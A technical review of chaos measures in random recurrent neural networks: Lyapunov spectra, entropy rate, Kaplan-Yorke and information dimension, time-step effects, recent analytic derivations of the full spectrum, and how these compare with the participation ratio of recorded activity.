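The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy rate has a definition that does not mention Lyapunov exponents. Divide the state space into cells and write down which cell the state is in at each step. Some sequences of n cells occur often and others rarely, and their entropy is

Hₙ = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all sequences of length n and p is the probability of each. The growth of Hₙ per unit of time, for long sequences, is the entropy rate for that division into cells. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy rate is the largest value that any division can give. A positive rate means that the record keeps supplying new information about the starting state, because states that began in the same cell later move into different ones.

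For example, the rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Let the two cells be the lower and upper halves of the interval. If the starting value is uniformly random, every sequence of n cells has probability 2⁻ⁿ and the entropy is n ln 2. The entropy rate is therefore ln 2 per step, which equals the rule's only Lyapunov exponent.

In general, Ruelle proved that the entropy rate is at most the sum of the positive exponents:

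h ≤ Σ λᵢ, summed over λᵢ > 0.

In the form that Engelken and colleagues cite, Pesin's formula states that the two sides are equal if and only if the invariant measure is a Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen (SRB) measure. The invariant measure is the distribution of states that the dynamics preserve. Roughly, an SRB measure must be smooth along the directions in which disturbances grow, although it may be broken up like a fractal across the other directions.

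The one-unit network with g = 2 is a case where equality fails. When its state rests exactly at 0, the exponent is ln 2, but the entropy rate is 0 because the state always stays in the same cell. The distribution is a single point, so it is not spread smoothly along the growing direction.

SRB measures have been proved to exist for several classes of systems, including hyperbolic systems, in which the angles between growing and shrinking directions stay away from zero. A simulation can test for this property. For chaotic systems driven by white noise, a theorem by Ledrappier and Young guarantees that the entropy rate equals the sum of the positive exponents. For the random tanh network without noise, Wang and Dai equate the two only "under the hypotheses of Pesin's identity", and Clark calls the sum itself the "entropy rate". Unless the SRB condition holds, the published entropy rates of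 such networks are upper bounds.

### What is proved about the dimension

Kaplan and Yorke conjectured in 1979 that, for typical systems, their formula gives the box-counting dimension of the attractor. This dimension describes how fast the number of cells needed to cover the attractor grows as the cells shrink, and it counts a rarely visited cell as much as a busy one. Later versions of the conjecture use the information dimension, which weights each cell by how often the state is there. If cell i has side ε and the state spends a fraction pᵢ of its time in it, the information dimension is

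D₁ = lim (ε → 0) [−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ] / ln(1/ε).

In the Lorenz system, if the conjecture holds, specifying the state twice as finely takes about 2.06 more bits.

The weighting matters because stretching rates differ from place to place on an attractor. Lorenz's equations have a fixed point at the origin, where the exponents are 11.83, −2.67 and −22.83. The formula gives 2.40 there, although a state resting at that point has dimension 0. *A short survey on Lyapunov dimension for finite dimensional dynamical systems* (2015) uses the largest value over the attractor, which for the Lorenz system is also about 2.40, whereas typical trajectories give 2.06. The largest value is useful for proving upper bounds, but we learn little from it about where the state spends its time.

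An independent calculation supports 2.06. In *The fractal property of the Lorenz attractor*, Viswanath (2004) used the stretching rates of 111,011 unstable periodic orbits to estimate the attractor's Hausdorff dimension, which is similar to the box-counting dimension but allows cells of different sizes. The estimate was 2.0627160, compared with 2.06215 from the long-run exponents.

In their preprint, Engelken and colleagues cite a proof that the box-counting dimension never exceeds the Kaplan-Yorke dimension. The box-counting dimension is at least as large as the Hausdorff dimension, so if both Lorenz figures are accurate, the gap of about 0.0006, though small, means the bound fails for exponents measured on typical trajectories. The bound does hold for the worst-case value.

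Mathematicians have proved the information-dimension version of the Kaplan-Yorke conjecture only for particular classes of systems. *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan-Yorke conjecture* (Gröger and Hunt, 2013) lists the main results. Young proved it in 1982 for smooth, invertible maps of two-dimensional surfaces with an SRB measure, and Ledrappier and Young proved it in 1988 for sequences of randomly chosen smooth, invertible maps. Other proofs cover families of systems with a few adjustable parameters. None of these results covers a deterministic network of a thousand units. The general conjecture is also imprecise, because it applies to "typical" systems and the word has no agreed definition.

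The simplest counterexamples consist of two systems that do not interact. A skinny baker's map acts on a pair of numbers. It applies the doubling rule to the first and multiplies the second by a constant below one half, adding a shift if the first number was in the upper half. A map with the constant 1/16 has exponents of 1 and −4 bits per step, and one with 1/4 has exponents of 1 and −2. The formula correctly gives their dimensions as 1.25 and 1.5.

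Considered as one system, the pair has exponents 1, 1, −2 and −4. The first three sum to zero, so the formula gives 3, but the true information dimension is 2.75, the sum of the separate ones. The formula overestimates because it assumes that slabs do not share cubes. Each step splits every slab into four, but many of the slabs differ only in the number that the first map shrinks strongly. These slabs are indistinguishable at the scale of the cubes, and the formula counts them separately.

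Gröger and Hunt then couple the maps by adding a smooth function of one map's state to the other map's shrinking number. This leaves all four exponents unchanged. When the map with the constant 1/16 drives the map with 1/4, the information dimension rises to 3 for almost all coupling functions, in a technical sense suited to spaces of functions. When the map with 1/4 drives the map with 1/16, the dimension stays at 2.75 for every coupling function.

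Gröger and Hunt conjecture that coupling in both directions typically makes the formula correct. If they are right, it should typically hold for a fully connected recurrent network, in which every unit influences every other. Coupling runs in only one direction in a stack of recurrent layers without feedback, or when one chaotic network drives another. Gröger and Hunt expect similar failures in many one-way systems of higher dimension, and suggest that a correct formula would have to treat the exponents of the driving and driven parts separately. Very weak feedback might not help in practice, because its effect on the dimension could appear only at scales too small to matter.

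Wang and Dai do not assume that their spectral formula equals "an actual attractor dimension", since they only need to compare one spectrum with another. This is reasonable for large networks. Clark calls the Kaplan-Yorke value the attractor dimension for convenience, and the name has become common. The Kaplan-Yorke value is computed from the exponents and is the dimension at which volumes neither grow nor shrink, whether or not it equals the information dimension.

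### Changes of coordinates

A smooth, reversible recoding of the state, for example from input currents to firing rates, leaves the exponents unchanged. To see why, let y = h(x) be the recoded state, and let H(n) be the matrix of partial derivatives of h at x(n). To follow a disturbance in the new coordinates for one step, convert it back to the old coordinates, apply the old Jacobian and convert it forward again:

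M′(n) = H(n + 1) M(n) H(n)⁻¹.

In a product of these matrices, each H(n)⁻¹ cancels the H(n) next to it. After m steps only the two outermost conversions remain:

M′(m) ⋯ M′(1) = H(m + 1) M(m) ⋯ M(1) H(1)⁻¹.

On a bounded attractor, the two conversions change the length of any axis by at most a factor that does not grow with m. An exponent is the logarithm of an axis's length, divided by the elapsed time, so the conversions' contribution goes to zero as m grows. The whole spectrum, the dimension and the entropy rate are therefore unchanged. By contrast, the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry most of the variance, changes when one variable is measured in different units.

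The argument applies only to the long-run limit. If the conversions change lengths by a factor of 100 in total, an exponent measured over 1,000 time constants can shift by ln 100/1,000 ≈ 0.005. Converting strongly driven units from currents to rates can shift it more. At a current of 10, the slope of tanh is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, whose logarithm is −18.6, so one such conversion could shift the exponent by nearly 0.02 over the same period.

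Adding a variable to the state can change the dimension considerably, because it is not just a change of coordinates. Suppose that a leaky unit receives a signal from the Lorenz system and sends nothing back. If disturbances to the unit decay at a rate of 1, the exponents become 0.906, 0, −1 and −14.57, and the formula gives 2.91 instead of 2.06. With a decay rate of 20, the new exponent comes last and the dimension stays at 2.06. Gröger and Hunt recount that researchers observed this effect of filters on chaotic signals in the 1980s. A slow unit combines inputs from a long stretch of the past, and its value need not be a smooth function of the Lorenz system's current state. A network's attractor dimension can thus depend on whether the state includes slow variables that receive input from the others but do not affect them.

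### Estimates from sampled points

The dimension can also be estimated without any exponents, from a large sample of states. Box counting is the most direct way. Grassberger and Procaccia's method counts pairs of points instead. It measures the fraction C(r) of pairs that lie closer together than a distance r. For small r this fraction is proportional to rᴰ, so the slope of log C(r) against log r gives a dimension. The result is the correlation dimension, D₂, which is never larger than the information dimension. Both belong to the family of Rényi dimensions,

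D_α = lim (ε → 0) [1/(α − 1)] ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / ln ε,

in which α = 0 gives the box-counting dimension, α = 2 the correlation dimension and the limit α → 1 the information dimension.

Engelken and colleagues consider such methods intractable for large networks, because the data they need grow exponentially with the dimension. A short calculation shows why. A sample of n points contains about n²/2 pairs. If the attractor has size R and dimension D, roughly a fraction (r/R)ᴰ of the pairs lie within r of each other. The slope is measurable only if at least one pair does, which requires

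n ≥ √2 (R/r)^(D/2).

Measuring the slope over a tenfold range of distances requires a minimum of about 15 points for the Lorenz attractor, 140,000 for an attractor of dimension 10, and 1.4 × 10²⁵ for one of dimension 50. A useful estimate would need many more, because these minimums leave only about one pair of points at the shortest distance, and one pair does not determine a slope. With a million points, the estimate cannot be much above 12, whatever the attractor's true dimension. Box counting needs even more points, because covering the same range takes about 10ᴰ cells for an attractor of dimension D, and the trajectory has to visit most of them.

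Even in three dimensions, sampled points can miss an attractor's fine structure. Viswanath notes that the Lorenz attractor looks like a single surface in ordinary simulations. Its first split into two sheets is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ wide, some five orders of magnitude smaller than the attractor. Covering the attractor with cells small enough to separate the sheets would take around 10¹⁰ cells.

The QR algorithm avoids this problem because it does not need to find two states that happen to be close together, and the computation it requires grows as a power of N rather than exponentially. But it needs the update rule, which is not available for recorded neurons.

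## The spectrum of randomly connected networks

Training usually starts from random weights, so the spectrum of a random network is the baseline for judging what training changes. If time is measured in units of the time constant τ, the leak alone makes every exponent −1, and the random connections spread the exponents around that value.

### The same shape at every size

Engelken and colleagues computed full spectra for networks of 200 to 10,000 units at g = 10, over 1,000 time constants in steps of δ = 0.1. When they plotted each exponent against its rank divided by N, the curves for the different sizes coincided. A network with ten times as many units therefore has ten times as many exponents in any given range. The attractor dimension and the entropy rate can both be calculated from the spectrum, so they also grow in proportion to N, and the simulations confirmed this over two orders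 of magnitude in N. Physicists call this extensive chaos.

Extensive chaos is easy to explain in a long chain of units that interact only with their neighbours, because distant parts hardly affect each other and a longer chain contains more of these nearly independent parts. This explanation does not apply to a random network, in which every unit connects to every other, and chaos in some other systems with all-to-all coupling is not extensive. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, who introduced the random tanh network in 1988, argued that its number of positive exponents should be proportional to N. Engelken and colleagues were the first to show this numerically in continuous time.

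The fastest-growing disturbance also involves a large part of the network. Its participation ratio, which is N if all units contribute equally and 1 if only one unit contributes, is about N/3 at any moment. A vector with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution would have the same ratio.

The shape of the spectrum depends on the coupling strength g. In the group's simulations of 1,000 units with steps of 0.01, averaged over 20 networks, the largest exponent grew with g, first quadratically, as (g − 1)²/2 just above the onset of chaos, and later logarithmically. The attractor dimension also rose, but peaked at less than 10% of N. A network of 1,000 units therefore has an attractor of fewer than 100 dimensions, even though any two units are almost uncorrelated in large networks.

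Just above g = 1, the dimension is much smaller than 10% of N. Below g = 1, the exponents are the real parts of the eigenvalues of J, minus 1, and their distribution is a semicircle centred on −1 with radius g. Slightly above g = 1, the Jacobian changes so slowly that Engelken and colleagues conjecture the distribution is still nearly a semicircle, with radius 1 + λ₁. If they are right, integrating the semicircle gives a fraction of positive exponents of about 0.6 λ₁^(3/2) and a dimension of about 1.3 λ₁^(3/2) N. At g = 1.2, where Wang and Dai obtain λ₁ = 0.0119, this is fewer than two dimensions per thousand units, so simulations of ordinary size approximate the large-N limit poorly near the onset of chaos.

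### Symmetry around −1

In a large continuous-time tanh network, each exponent −1 + a is paired with another close to −1 − a. At g = 2.5, the largest exponent is about 0.18, so the smallest should be about −2.18. Increasing g only redistributes growth and contraction among the directions, because the average exponent is fixed at −1.

To see where the symmetry comes from, remove the leak by multiplying every disturbance by eᵗ. The rescaled disturbance w then obeys

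dw/dt = J D(t) w,

where D(t) holds the slopes of tanh. Running this equation backwards in time replaces J by −J and reverses the order of the slopes. It also turns growth into decay, so every exponent changes sign. A weight matrix −J is exactly as probable as J. If the slopes are independent of J and have the same statistics in both directions of time, the backward spectrum must have the same distribution as the forward one. A distribution that stays the same when all its signs change is symmetric around zero, and putting the leak back moves the centre to −1.

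Engelken and colleagues give a similar argument, but they reverse the whole network instead of only the disturbances. Their equation for the reversed network keeps the factors e^(t/τ) and e^(−t/τ) unchanged, although reversing time should swap them. With the factors swapped, the reversed network would have a leak that amplifies activity, so it would not be an ordinary network with weights −J. Reversing only the disturbances avoids this problem but requires slopes that are independent of the weights. That independence holds only in the mean-field description of a very large network, where each unit's current is a random signal with the same statistics forwards and backwards.

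The simulations support the symmetry, as the measured departure from it shrank towards zero with smaller time steps. The zero exponent for the direction of motion is always an exception, because it has no matching exponent at −2. Training can break the symmetry more thoroughly, since a trained network may behave very differently when all its weights change sign.

### The time step

A coarse time step can turn decaying directions into growing ones. The effect is easiest to calculate at the silent state, where the Jacobian is constant. Clark gives the exponents there as

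λ = (1/δ) ln |1 − δ + δμ|,

where μ runs over the eigenvalues of J. As δ goes to zero, this becomes the real part of μ minus 1. Take g = 3 and the eigenvalue 3i, which describes a pure rotation. In continuous time the leak makes the rotating disturbance decay at a rate of −1. With δ = 0.5, the exponent is ln|0.5 + 1.5i|/0.5 ≈ +0.92. Each step follows the tangent of the circle and so ends up outside it, and the leak is too weak to pull the disturbance back in.

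The eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 3 evenly, so we can count the growing directions by area. In continuous time, directions grow where the real part of μ exceeds 1, which is 29% of the disk. With δ = 0.5, they grow where μ lies outside a circle of radius 2 centred on −1, which is 56% of the disk. A chaotic network does not stay at the silent state, but its trajectory passes through states where many slopes are steep, and the same overshoot occurs there.

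Engelken and colleagues varied the time step δ in chaotic networks of 1,000 units at g = 10. As δ increased, most exponents fell, but the number of positive ones grew. The largest exponent changed only moderately, dipping and then rising. The entropy rate and the attractor dimension both rose strongly, and the spectrum lost its symmetry. By their formula, the mean exponent falls from −1 to about −1.39 at δ = 0.5 and to minus infinity at δ = 1, where there is no leak.

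The difference is also large near the onset of chaos. For δ = 1, Engelken and colleagues approximate the spectrum as λᵢ ≈ λ₁ + ½ ln(1 − i/N). When λ₁ is small, the sum of the leading exponents reaches zero at i ≈ 4λ₁N, which gives the attractor dimension. If λ₁ = 0.01 per unit of time, the dimension is about 4% of N, compared with 0.13% from the semicircle estimate for continuous time. Two networks with the same largest exponent can thus differ about thirtyfold in dimension because of the time step alone.

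A coarse step therefore inflates the reported dimension if the continuous-time network is the subject of study. If the subject is the discrete-time network itself, as is common in machine learning, the larger value is correct, but the 10% ceiling does not apply to it. A coarse step barely changes the largest exponent, so checking that exponent alone would not reveal the inflation. The size comparison described earlier used δ = 0.1 at g = 10, so its dimensions are probably somewhat too high for a continuous-time network, but this does not affect the finding that they grow in proportion to N.

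### Calculating the spectrum without simulating a network

In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers could calculate only the largest exponent, and they named the full distribution as an open problem. In October 2026, Clark derived the rest of the spectrum for very large N by turning it into a counting problem.

Multiplying the Jacobian at every step by e^(−δs), for a chosen number s, lowers every exponent by s. The directions that then decay are those whose original exponents were below s, so counting them gives the number of exponents below s. Repeating the count for many values of s gives the whole spectrum.

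To count the decaying directions, Clark adds a small kick to the disturbance at a single step and looks for the one response that approaches zero in both the distant future and the distant past. Suppose that after the shift, one direction halves at each step and another doubles, and both receive a kick of size 1. In the halving direction, the response is zero before the kick and then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the doubling direction, anything left after the kick would grow forever, so the response has to come before the kick. It builds up as −1/8, −1/4, −1/2, and the next doubling brings it to −1, which the kick cancels. Immediately after the kick, the response is therefore nonzero only in the halving direction.

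The same happens in a network of N units. If we kick each unit in turn and measure how much of the kick is in that unit immediately afterwards, the N measurements add up to the number of decaying directions. This is exact for any finite N, provided no exponent equals s.

The cavity method simplifies the calculation for a large network by adding one extra unit and working out how the other units respond to it and act back on it. Because the weights are random, most of these effects average out. This leaves the known mean-field description of the unit's activity and two functions that describe how the rest of the network passes disturbances back to the unit after a delay. The extra unit is statistically the same as the others, so its own responses must reproduce those two functions. A computer finds them by repeated substitution, averaging over many sampled histories of a single unit's tanh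 slope.

As a check, Clark analytically recovered two known results from the equations, the spectrum at the silent state and the largest exponent in the chaotic regime. He also simulated networks of 4,096 units at g = 3 and g = 5, with time steps from 0.05 to 0.5, and the full spectra agreed closely with the theory. In the theory, the dimension and entropy rate per unit approach definite limits as N grows, which accounts for the extensive chaos seen in simulations.

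The derivation has an unproved step. To pick out the right response, Clark adds a small penalty on its size and removes it at the end. The exact count requires removing the penalty before N goes to infinity, but the cavity method works only in the opposite order. He assumes that the order makes no difference, which he notes is a routine assumption in calculations with random matrices, and relies on agreement with simulations to support it. He says a rigorous proof is beyond his expertise.

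Clark also states that an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced the first derivation. He had believed that the problem could not be solved analytically, but after a short prompt and 100 minutes of work, Astra returned a set of single-unit equations whose solution matched simulations. Clark found that derivation hard to interpret, and arrived at the simpler one above while working with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for both the theory and the simulations, so a check by another group would be particularly useful.

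### A second derivation and its errors

Wang and Dai provide such a check. They were finishing their own calculation when they learned of Clark's. They start from a determinant that contains the growth rates of volumes of every dimension. They average it over the random weights using a matrix Dyson equation, which is a self-consistent equation for the average inverse of a large random matrix. Their method also gives spectra for short observation times. They used the model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to help with the analysis, code and drafting.

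The two derivations are less independent than they look. Wang and Dai's derivation and the one that GPT-6 Astra gave Clark both use a matrix Dyson equation and the same theorem about determinants. Neither paper proves that the limits can be exchanged. The simulations are separate, however, and Wang and Dai report their errors in detail.

For each threshold, they compared the predicted fraction of exponents above it with the fraction in simulated networks, extrapolated to large N. The largest discrepancy across thresholds was 0.007 at g = 1.2 and g = 1.5, 0.016 at g = 2.5, and 0.018 at g = 3. They fixed the prediction for g = 2.5 before running the reference simulations for that value. The discrepancies are well within the combined uncertainties, but those uncertainties are large, ranging from 0.055 to 0.13.

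An error of 0.007 is small for the spectrum as a whole, but at g = 1.2 it is about nine times the fraction of positive exponents, which the semicircle estimate puts near 0.0008 and which determines the entropy rate. Wang and Dai therefore calculated the unstable part of the spectrum more precisely at g = 2.5. The fraction of positive exponents, their sum and the Kaplan-Yorke dimension all came within about 3% of the simulated values. This is a weaker test than the one they fixed in advance, because they already knew the simulated values at g = 2.5. Their largest exponent agreed with an established mean-field calculation to within 0.000003 at g = 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5.

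### Replaying the slopes at a different speed

The Jacobian at any moment depends only on the weights and the current slopes. Wang and Dai tested whether many snapshots of the Jacobian are enough to obtain the spectrum without following the network through time. They changed how fast the slopes vary while keeping everything about the snapshots the same.

One calculation uses a random slope history for every unit, with the statistics that mean-field theory predicts at g = 1.3, and weights drawn independently of these histories. It measures how disturbances grow when the histories play at normal speed and at higher speeds, with the leak unchanged. Speeding up a history does not change how often each slope value occurs, so the distribution of the Jacobian at any one moment stays the same. The exponents also average exactly −1 at every speed, so the total contraction stays the same.

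At N = 4,096, playing the histories three times as fast reduced the number of positive exponents from 10.0 to 2.5, averaged over four weight matrices that were each run at both speeds. The 95% interval for the reduction of 7.5 was 6.6 to 8.4. At N = 2,048, the reduction was 3.75, with an interval of 2.2 to 5.3, and halving the time step did not change any of the counts of positive exponents. Four matrices is a small sample, but the effect is much larger than the variation between them.

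If the slopes hardly change, a disturbance has time to turn towards the directions that the current pattern of slopes amplifies most. The largest exponent is then −1 + g√⟨d²⟩, where d is a unit's slope and angle brackets denote an average. If the slopes change extremely fast, only their average affects a disturbance, and the largest exponent is −1 + g⟨d⟩. The average of a varying quantity is smaller than its root mean square, so fast variation weakens growth. Mean-field theory also requires g⟨d⟩ to be below 1 in the chaotic state, because otherwise the activity's correlations would not decay over time. Infinitely fast replay would therefore make the largest exponent negative and remove the instability.

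For example, Engelken and colleagues list a network with g = 1.365, in which the variance of the currents is 0.5. The average slope is about 0.726 and the root mean square slope about 0.770. The largest exponent would be about +0.050 if the slopes were frozen and about −0.009 if they varied infinitely fast. The true value, with the slopes varying at their natural speed, is +0.030.

Snapshots of the Jacobian therefore do not determine the unstable part of the spectrum, and two networks with identical snapshot statistics can differ several-fold in their number of positive exponents. This seems to conflict with Engelken and colleagues' finding that shuffling the order of the Jacobians barely changes the spectrum close to g = 1, but the change from 10.0 to 2.5 positive exponents involves only 0.2% of the spectrum, so a comparison of full spectra could easily miss it.

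The replayed system's weights do not generate its slopes, so it is not a working network and has no attractor of its own. Wang and Dai treat its Kaplan-Yorke value only as a summary of the spectrum. Their theory was slightly off for some replay results. At normal speed and N = 4,096, it predicted 24.0 exponents above −0.02, but the simulations averaged 22.75, with an interval of 22.0 to 23.5. This error does not undermine the effect of speed, which they measured directly.

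### Does the entropy rate fall at strong coupling?

The largest exponent keeps growing with g, but the number of positive exponents eventually falls. Strong weights push most units onto the flat parts of the tanh curve, so fewer units contribute to the unstable directions at any moment. The entropy rate depends on the size and number of positive exponents, and the studies describe its behaviour at large g differently.

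In the large-g simulations by Engelken and colleagues, the entropy rate peaks and then falls as g increases. Clark finds instead that the entropy rate rises with g over the whole range he examined, for δ = 0.25, for δ = 0.5 and in continuous time. In his calculations, the attractor dimension at δ = 0.5 peaks near g = 10.

One case with exact formulas suggests that these results are compatible. For a discrete-time hard-tanh network with δ = 1, Engelken and colleagues derive the finite exponents as

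λᵢ = λ₁ + ½ ln(1 − i/(pN)),

where p is the fraction of units that are not clipped. The largest exponent is λ₁ = ½ ln(g²p). Solving the mean-field equation for p and inserting it gives the following values.

| g | Unclipped fraction p | λ₁ | Dimension / N | Entropy rate / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.050 |
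| 5 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.050 |

The dimension peaks near g = 2 and the entropy rate near g = 5. Once λ₁ exceeds ½, the finite exponents sum to more than zero, so the dimension equals the number of unclipped units and falls as more units are clipped. The entropy rate can keep rising while the dimension falls, as in Clark's results for δ = 0.5, because the remaining positive exponents are larger.

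Clark's range of g probably ends before the entropy rate peaks. The evidence for a peak in continuous time comes from simulations of three random networks per setting. At very large g, the largest exponent in these simulations flattened instead of growing logarithmically. It flattened less with 3,000 units than with 2,000, so network size affects the results there, although the peaks did not move. Solving Clark's equations at larger g would show whether the entropy rate also falls in an infinite network.

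### Heavy-tailed weights

Measurements of synaptic strength in the brains of mammals and flies show heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few connections are far stronger than the rest. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied discrete-time tanh networks without a leak, with weights drawn from Lévy α-stable distributions. The weights are normally distributed at α = 2, and smaller values of α produce more extreme outliers.

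In an infinite network with α below 2, theory predicts that the silent state is unstable however weak the coupling is, so there is no threshold for chaos. Xie and colleagues showed that finite networks have a threshold. They calculated the coupling at which small disturbances stop dying out in a simplified network that draws new weights at every step. For α below 2, this threshold falls very slowly as the network grows, in proportion to 1/(ln N)^(1/α). At α = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers it by only about a quarter. In simulations with fixed weights, thresholds were scattered around the predicted value, with less scatter in larger networks.

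Above the threshold, the largest exponent rose more slowly with g when the tails were heavier. Networks with heavier tails therefore stayed close to the boundary between stability and chaos over a wider range of coupling strengths. For α below 1, the largest exponent rose to around zero and then became negative again as g increased further, so strong coupling made the network stable.

Among networks with 1,000 units, those with heavier tails had a lower attractor dimension throughout the region near the onset of chaos. They also had fewer exponents close to zero, so disturbances persisted for a long time in fewer directions. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which heavy tails make the network less sensitive to the exact coupling strength but leave it with fewer slow directions for storing information. Their networks were untrained, so the claim about storage remains a prediction.

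Two things limit the comparison with the networks described earlier. The study averaged the exponents over only 100 steps, after a long warm-up of the network state, and errors of about 0.01 per step would matter where the largest exponents are close to zero. The threshold also moves with N, so a heavy-tailed network at fixed g becomes more chaotic as it grows. This means a dimension measured at 1,000 units cannot simply be scaled up to a larger network, although it can be with normally distributed weights.

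### Threshold-linear units

Biological neurons rarely fire near their maximum rate, so saturation may not be what keeps their activity bounded. Engelken and colleagues also studied networks of threshold-linear units (ReLUs), which never saturate at high input. The weights in these networks have a negative mean, and the inhibition they produce cancels a strong constant excitatory input. Neuroscientists call such networks balanced.

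With 4,000 units, the results resembled those for tanh. The largest exponent grew with g, while the entropy rate and the attractor dimension each peaked at a smaller g than in the tanh networks and then fell. The group computed only the top 200 exponents. These are enough to find the dimension only if their cumulative sum reaches zero, so the dimension presumably stayed below 5% of N. At much larger g the activity grows without bound, so there is no strong-coupling limit to compare with that of the tanh network.

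The symmetry around −1 disappears in the threshold-linear network because reversing the sign of its weights would turn inhibition into excitation, and the network would no longer be typical of its kind. The low dimension and the peaks in both measures occur with either type of unit, and extensive chaos also appears in simulations of balanced spiking networks. The symmetry and the exact ceiling on the dimension depend on the units, the weights and the time step, so the most informative baseline for a trained network is a random network that matches it in these respects. This baseline also receives the same input, since varying input can suppress chaos.

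## Attractor dimension compared with the dimension of recorded activity

Experimenters have recordings of a brain but not its update rule, and the "dimension" in their papers usually comes from the covariance matrix of the recorded activity. This dimension and the attractor dimension measure different things, and either can be many times larger than the other.

### The participation ratio

Suppose that an experimenter records N units for a long time and calculates the covariance of every pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the resulting matrix and finds N perpendicular directions in the state space, along which the activity varies independently in the sense of having no correlation. The matrix's eigenvalues c₁, …, c_N are the variances along these directions. The participation ratio is

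PR = (c₁ + ⋯ + c_N)² / (c₁² + ⋯ + c_N²).

If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D²/D = D. If those D variances are unequal, the ratio is smaller than D, and it falls to 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Many papers divide the ratio by N to express it as a fraction of the network's size.

Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, call the participation ratio one of the most common tools for measuring the dimension of neural activity. It can be computed from recorded activity alone, so it applies equally well to neurons and to the hidden units of a trained network. It also avoids an arbitrary cut-off, unlike the other common measure, which is the number of principal components needed to account for a chosen share of the variance, often 95%.

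The calculation does not even require the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the units' variances, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. If every unit has variance 1 and the correlations between different units have a mean square of r², then

PR = N / (1 + (N − 1) r²).

This formula shows how activity can have low dimension even when the units are almost uncorrelated. With 10,000 units and typical correlations of 0.03, too weak to notice in any single pair, the participation ratio is 1,000, because each unit's tiny squared correlations add up over the 9,999 other units.

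The same formula applies to a random sample of the units, which is all that most experiments record. For a sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the participation ratio is about 527, and for 100 units it is about 92. The second value is close to the number of recorded units, so it gives almost no information about the network.

Short recordings introduce another error. For uncorrelated units of equal variance, T independent samples give a participation ratio of about NT/(N + T), so 1,000 samples of 1,000 such units give about 500 instead of 1,000. Successive moments of a recording are also not independent samples. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2023) reports simulations in which the leading principal components of a random tanh network change many times more slowly than single units. The recording therefore has to be long compared with the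 timescales of these components.

### A loop and a cube

Two made-up examples show that the participation ratio can be far too high or far too low as a guide to attractor dimension.

If a network's activity repeats with a fixed period and consists of ten harmonics of equal size, from cos t and sin t up to cos 10t and sin 10t, its participation ratio is 20 because the 20 signals have equal variances and are uncorrelated. Its attractor dimension is 1 because the state travels round a closed orbit, where the time t since the start of the cycle determines all 20 values. Each additional harmonic of the same size raises the participation ratio by two without changing the attractor dimension.

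A neural version of this example is a network of 100 units that become active one after another in a repeating sequence. If the bursts are equally long, with no overlaps or gaps, the participation ratio is about 99, although the attractor is a one-dimensional loop.

In the second example, 21 units each follow the doubling rule x → 2x mod 1 without influencing one another. Their states fill a 21-dimensional cube evenly, so the attractor dimension and the participation ratio are both 21. Now multiply the first unit's value by 10, which multiplies its variance by 100. The variances are in the proportions 100, 1, 1, …, 1, and the participation ratio falls to

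120² / (100² + 20) ≈ 1.44.

The attractor dimension remains 21, because the multiplication is a smooth and reversible change of coordinates.

| Activity | Participation ratio | Components for 95% of variance | Attractor dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (one harmonic) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loop with ten equal harmonics | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 21-dimensional cube | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The same cube, one side ten times longer | 1.44 | 15 | 21 |

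The last row also shows that two standard ways of counting principal components can disagree tenfold on the same data.

In a 2021 review, the neuroscientists Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish two meanings of "dimension" that are often confused. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify the state's position in that subspace. The loop has an embedding dimension of 20 and an intrinsic dimension of 1, while the cube has 21 for both, whatever the lengths of its sides.

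The embedding dimension is never smaller than the intrinsic dimension, because a set of states cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. The participation ratio can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension because it weights directions by their variance, so directions with little variance add little to it. It overstates the intrinsic dimension when the attractor is curved and understates it when the variances are very unequal. Real networks usually meet both conditions at once, so the participation ratio and the attractor dimension could agree by chance.

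Because the participation ratio depends on the units of measurement, it also depends on how researchers prepare their data. Neuroscientists often z-score their data by subtracting each neuron's mean activity and dividing by its standard deviation. Z-scoring the stretched cube would return its participation ratio from 1.44 to 21. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) showed that when some neurons in a network have a stronger output than others, the raw firing rates have a lower participation ratio than the normalised ones. Published values are therefore hard to compare unless researchers prepared their data in the same way.

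### Both measures in random tanh networks

Engelken and colleagues calculated the attractor dimension and a PCA-based dimension for the same random tanh networks. They applied PCA separately to the units' input currents and firing rates. Like the attractor dimension, both PCA-based dimensions grew in proportion to N and increased with g just above the onset of chaos. At strong coupling they levelled off at different values, whereas the attractor dimension peaked and then declined.

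Clark and colleagues calculated the participation ratio in 2023 with a version of the cavity method that adds two units to the network instead of one, to get the correlation between them. As the coupling strength g goes to infinity, the participation ratio approaches 6.02% of N for the currents and 12.6% for the firing rates. The attractor dimension of the continuous-time network stays below 10% of N, so at very strong coupling the participation ratio of the firing rates is at least a quarter larger. The currents give about half the value that the rates do, even though each determines the other exactly.

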